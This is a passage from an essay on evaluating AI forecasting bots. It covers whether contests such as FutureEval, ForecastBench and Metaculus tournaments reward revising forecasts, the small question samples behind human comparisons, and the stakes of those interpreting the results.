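A contest might ask in July whether the minister will leave office by 31 December. A model relying on its weights would say 0.15, while a good bot finds the inquiry and the coalition partner's demand and answers 0.63. In one sense the documents have updated the forecast from the training cutoff to July, but only a contest that scores the bot's later forecasts can test whether it would respond sensibly to a new article in September.

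FutureEval scores only the forecast in force when the question closes after an hour and a half. Metaculus (2026) said in announcing the summer season that these tournaments "do not require updating". ForecastBench asks for one forecast on each market question and up to eight on each dataset question. The forecasts on a dataset question differ only in the date that settles them, from one week to ten years ahead. The forecaster submits them all together, so none of them is a revision.

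A contest can reward forecasters for revising their predictions by averaging their scores over the whole time a question is open. For example, a question might ask whether a minister will leave office and stay open for 100 days. If a forecaster starts at 0.3 and moves to 0.63 on day 40, and the minister does leave, the forecaster's average squared error is 0.4 × 0.49 + 0.6 × 0.137, or 0.28. Someone who stayed at 0.3 would have an error of 0.49. If the contest scored only opening forecasts, the two would tie.

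Metaculus has a score of this kind, and its Market Pulse tournaments, which are open to bots, require them to keep updating their forecasts while a question is open. Bots may also monitor the news during a Metaculus Cup. De Neufville reports that, for one Cup question, Preseen's agent followed Vatican newsletters for changes to the Pope's travel plans. But a bot's final ranking doesn't show how much it gained from revising and how much from a good opening forecast. To measure this, the organisers could score every bot twice, once on the forecasts it made and once as if it had kept its first forecast throughout. The difference would measure the value of updating, without leakage. So far the most detailed evidence on series of forecasts comes from backtests such as *Forecast-Dojo* and *FutureSim*.

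### Small samples and interested parties

The human comparisons involve few questions. The Pros answered 99 in spring 2026, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had been settled by August. Those 57 count for half of the superforecasters' overall score, as much as their 521 dataset questions. There are even fewer independent events, since several questions can depend on one crisis. For this reason, Metaculus gives less weight to some related questions in the bot tournament, but it gives every question full weight in the comparison with the Pros.

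Humans and current models have answered none of the same questions on ForecastBench, so the institute links them through intermediate models that answered some of both sets. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objects to this in *Not So Fast*, arguing that a human standard fixed in 2024 is inadequate for judging systems that improve every month. Its earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, points out that the questions settled so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons, and that dataset questions dominate. The published index also changes for reasons unrelated to skill. Dominus calculates that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, though their forecasts had not changed, because the reference value used to convert scores into the index had risen.

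FutureEval compares bots with live human forecasters each season, but the bots keep changing. Developers may replace a bot's model mid-season, and most of the leading bots use the newest model. A later season therefore can't show how well last year's frozen model still forecasts, even with an up-to-date store. Metaculus's own bots come closer to such a test because they stay the same throughout a season.

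Many of the people interpreting these results have a stake in them. Good Judgment would lose business if machines matched its forecasters. De Neufville, who now thinks that AI agents are close to top human performance, discloses in the post that he works with Preseen. Metaculus runs the contest it reports on, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donate money for the entrants' use of AI models. The objections to ForecastBench's human standard are still sound, and the institute lists the main one among its own caveats.
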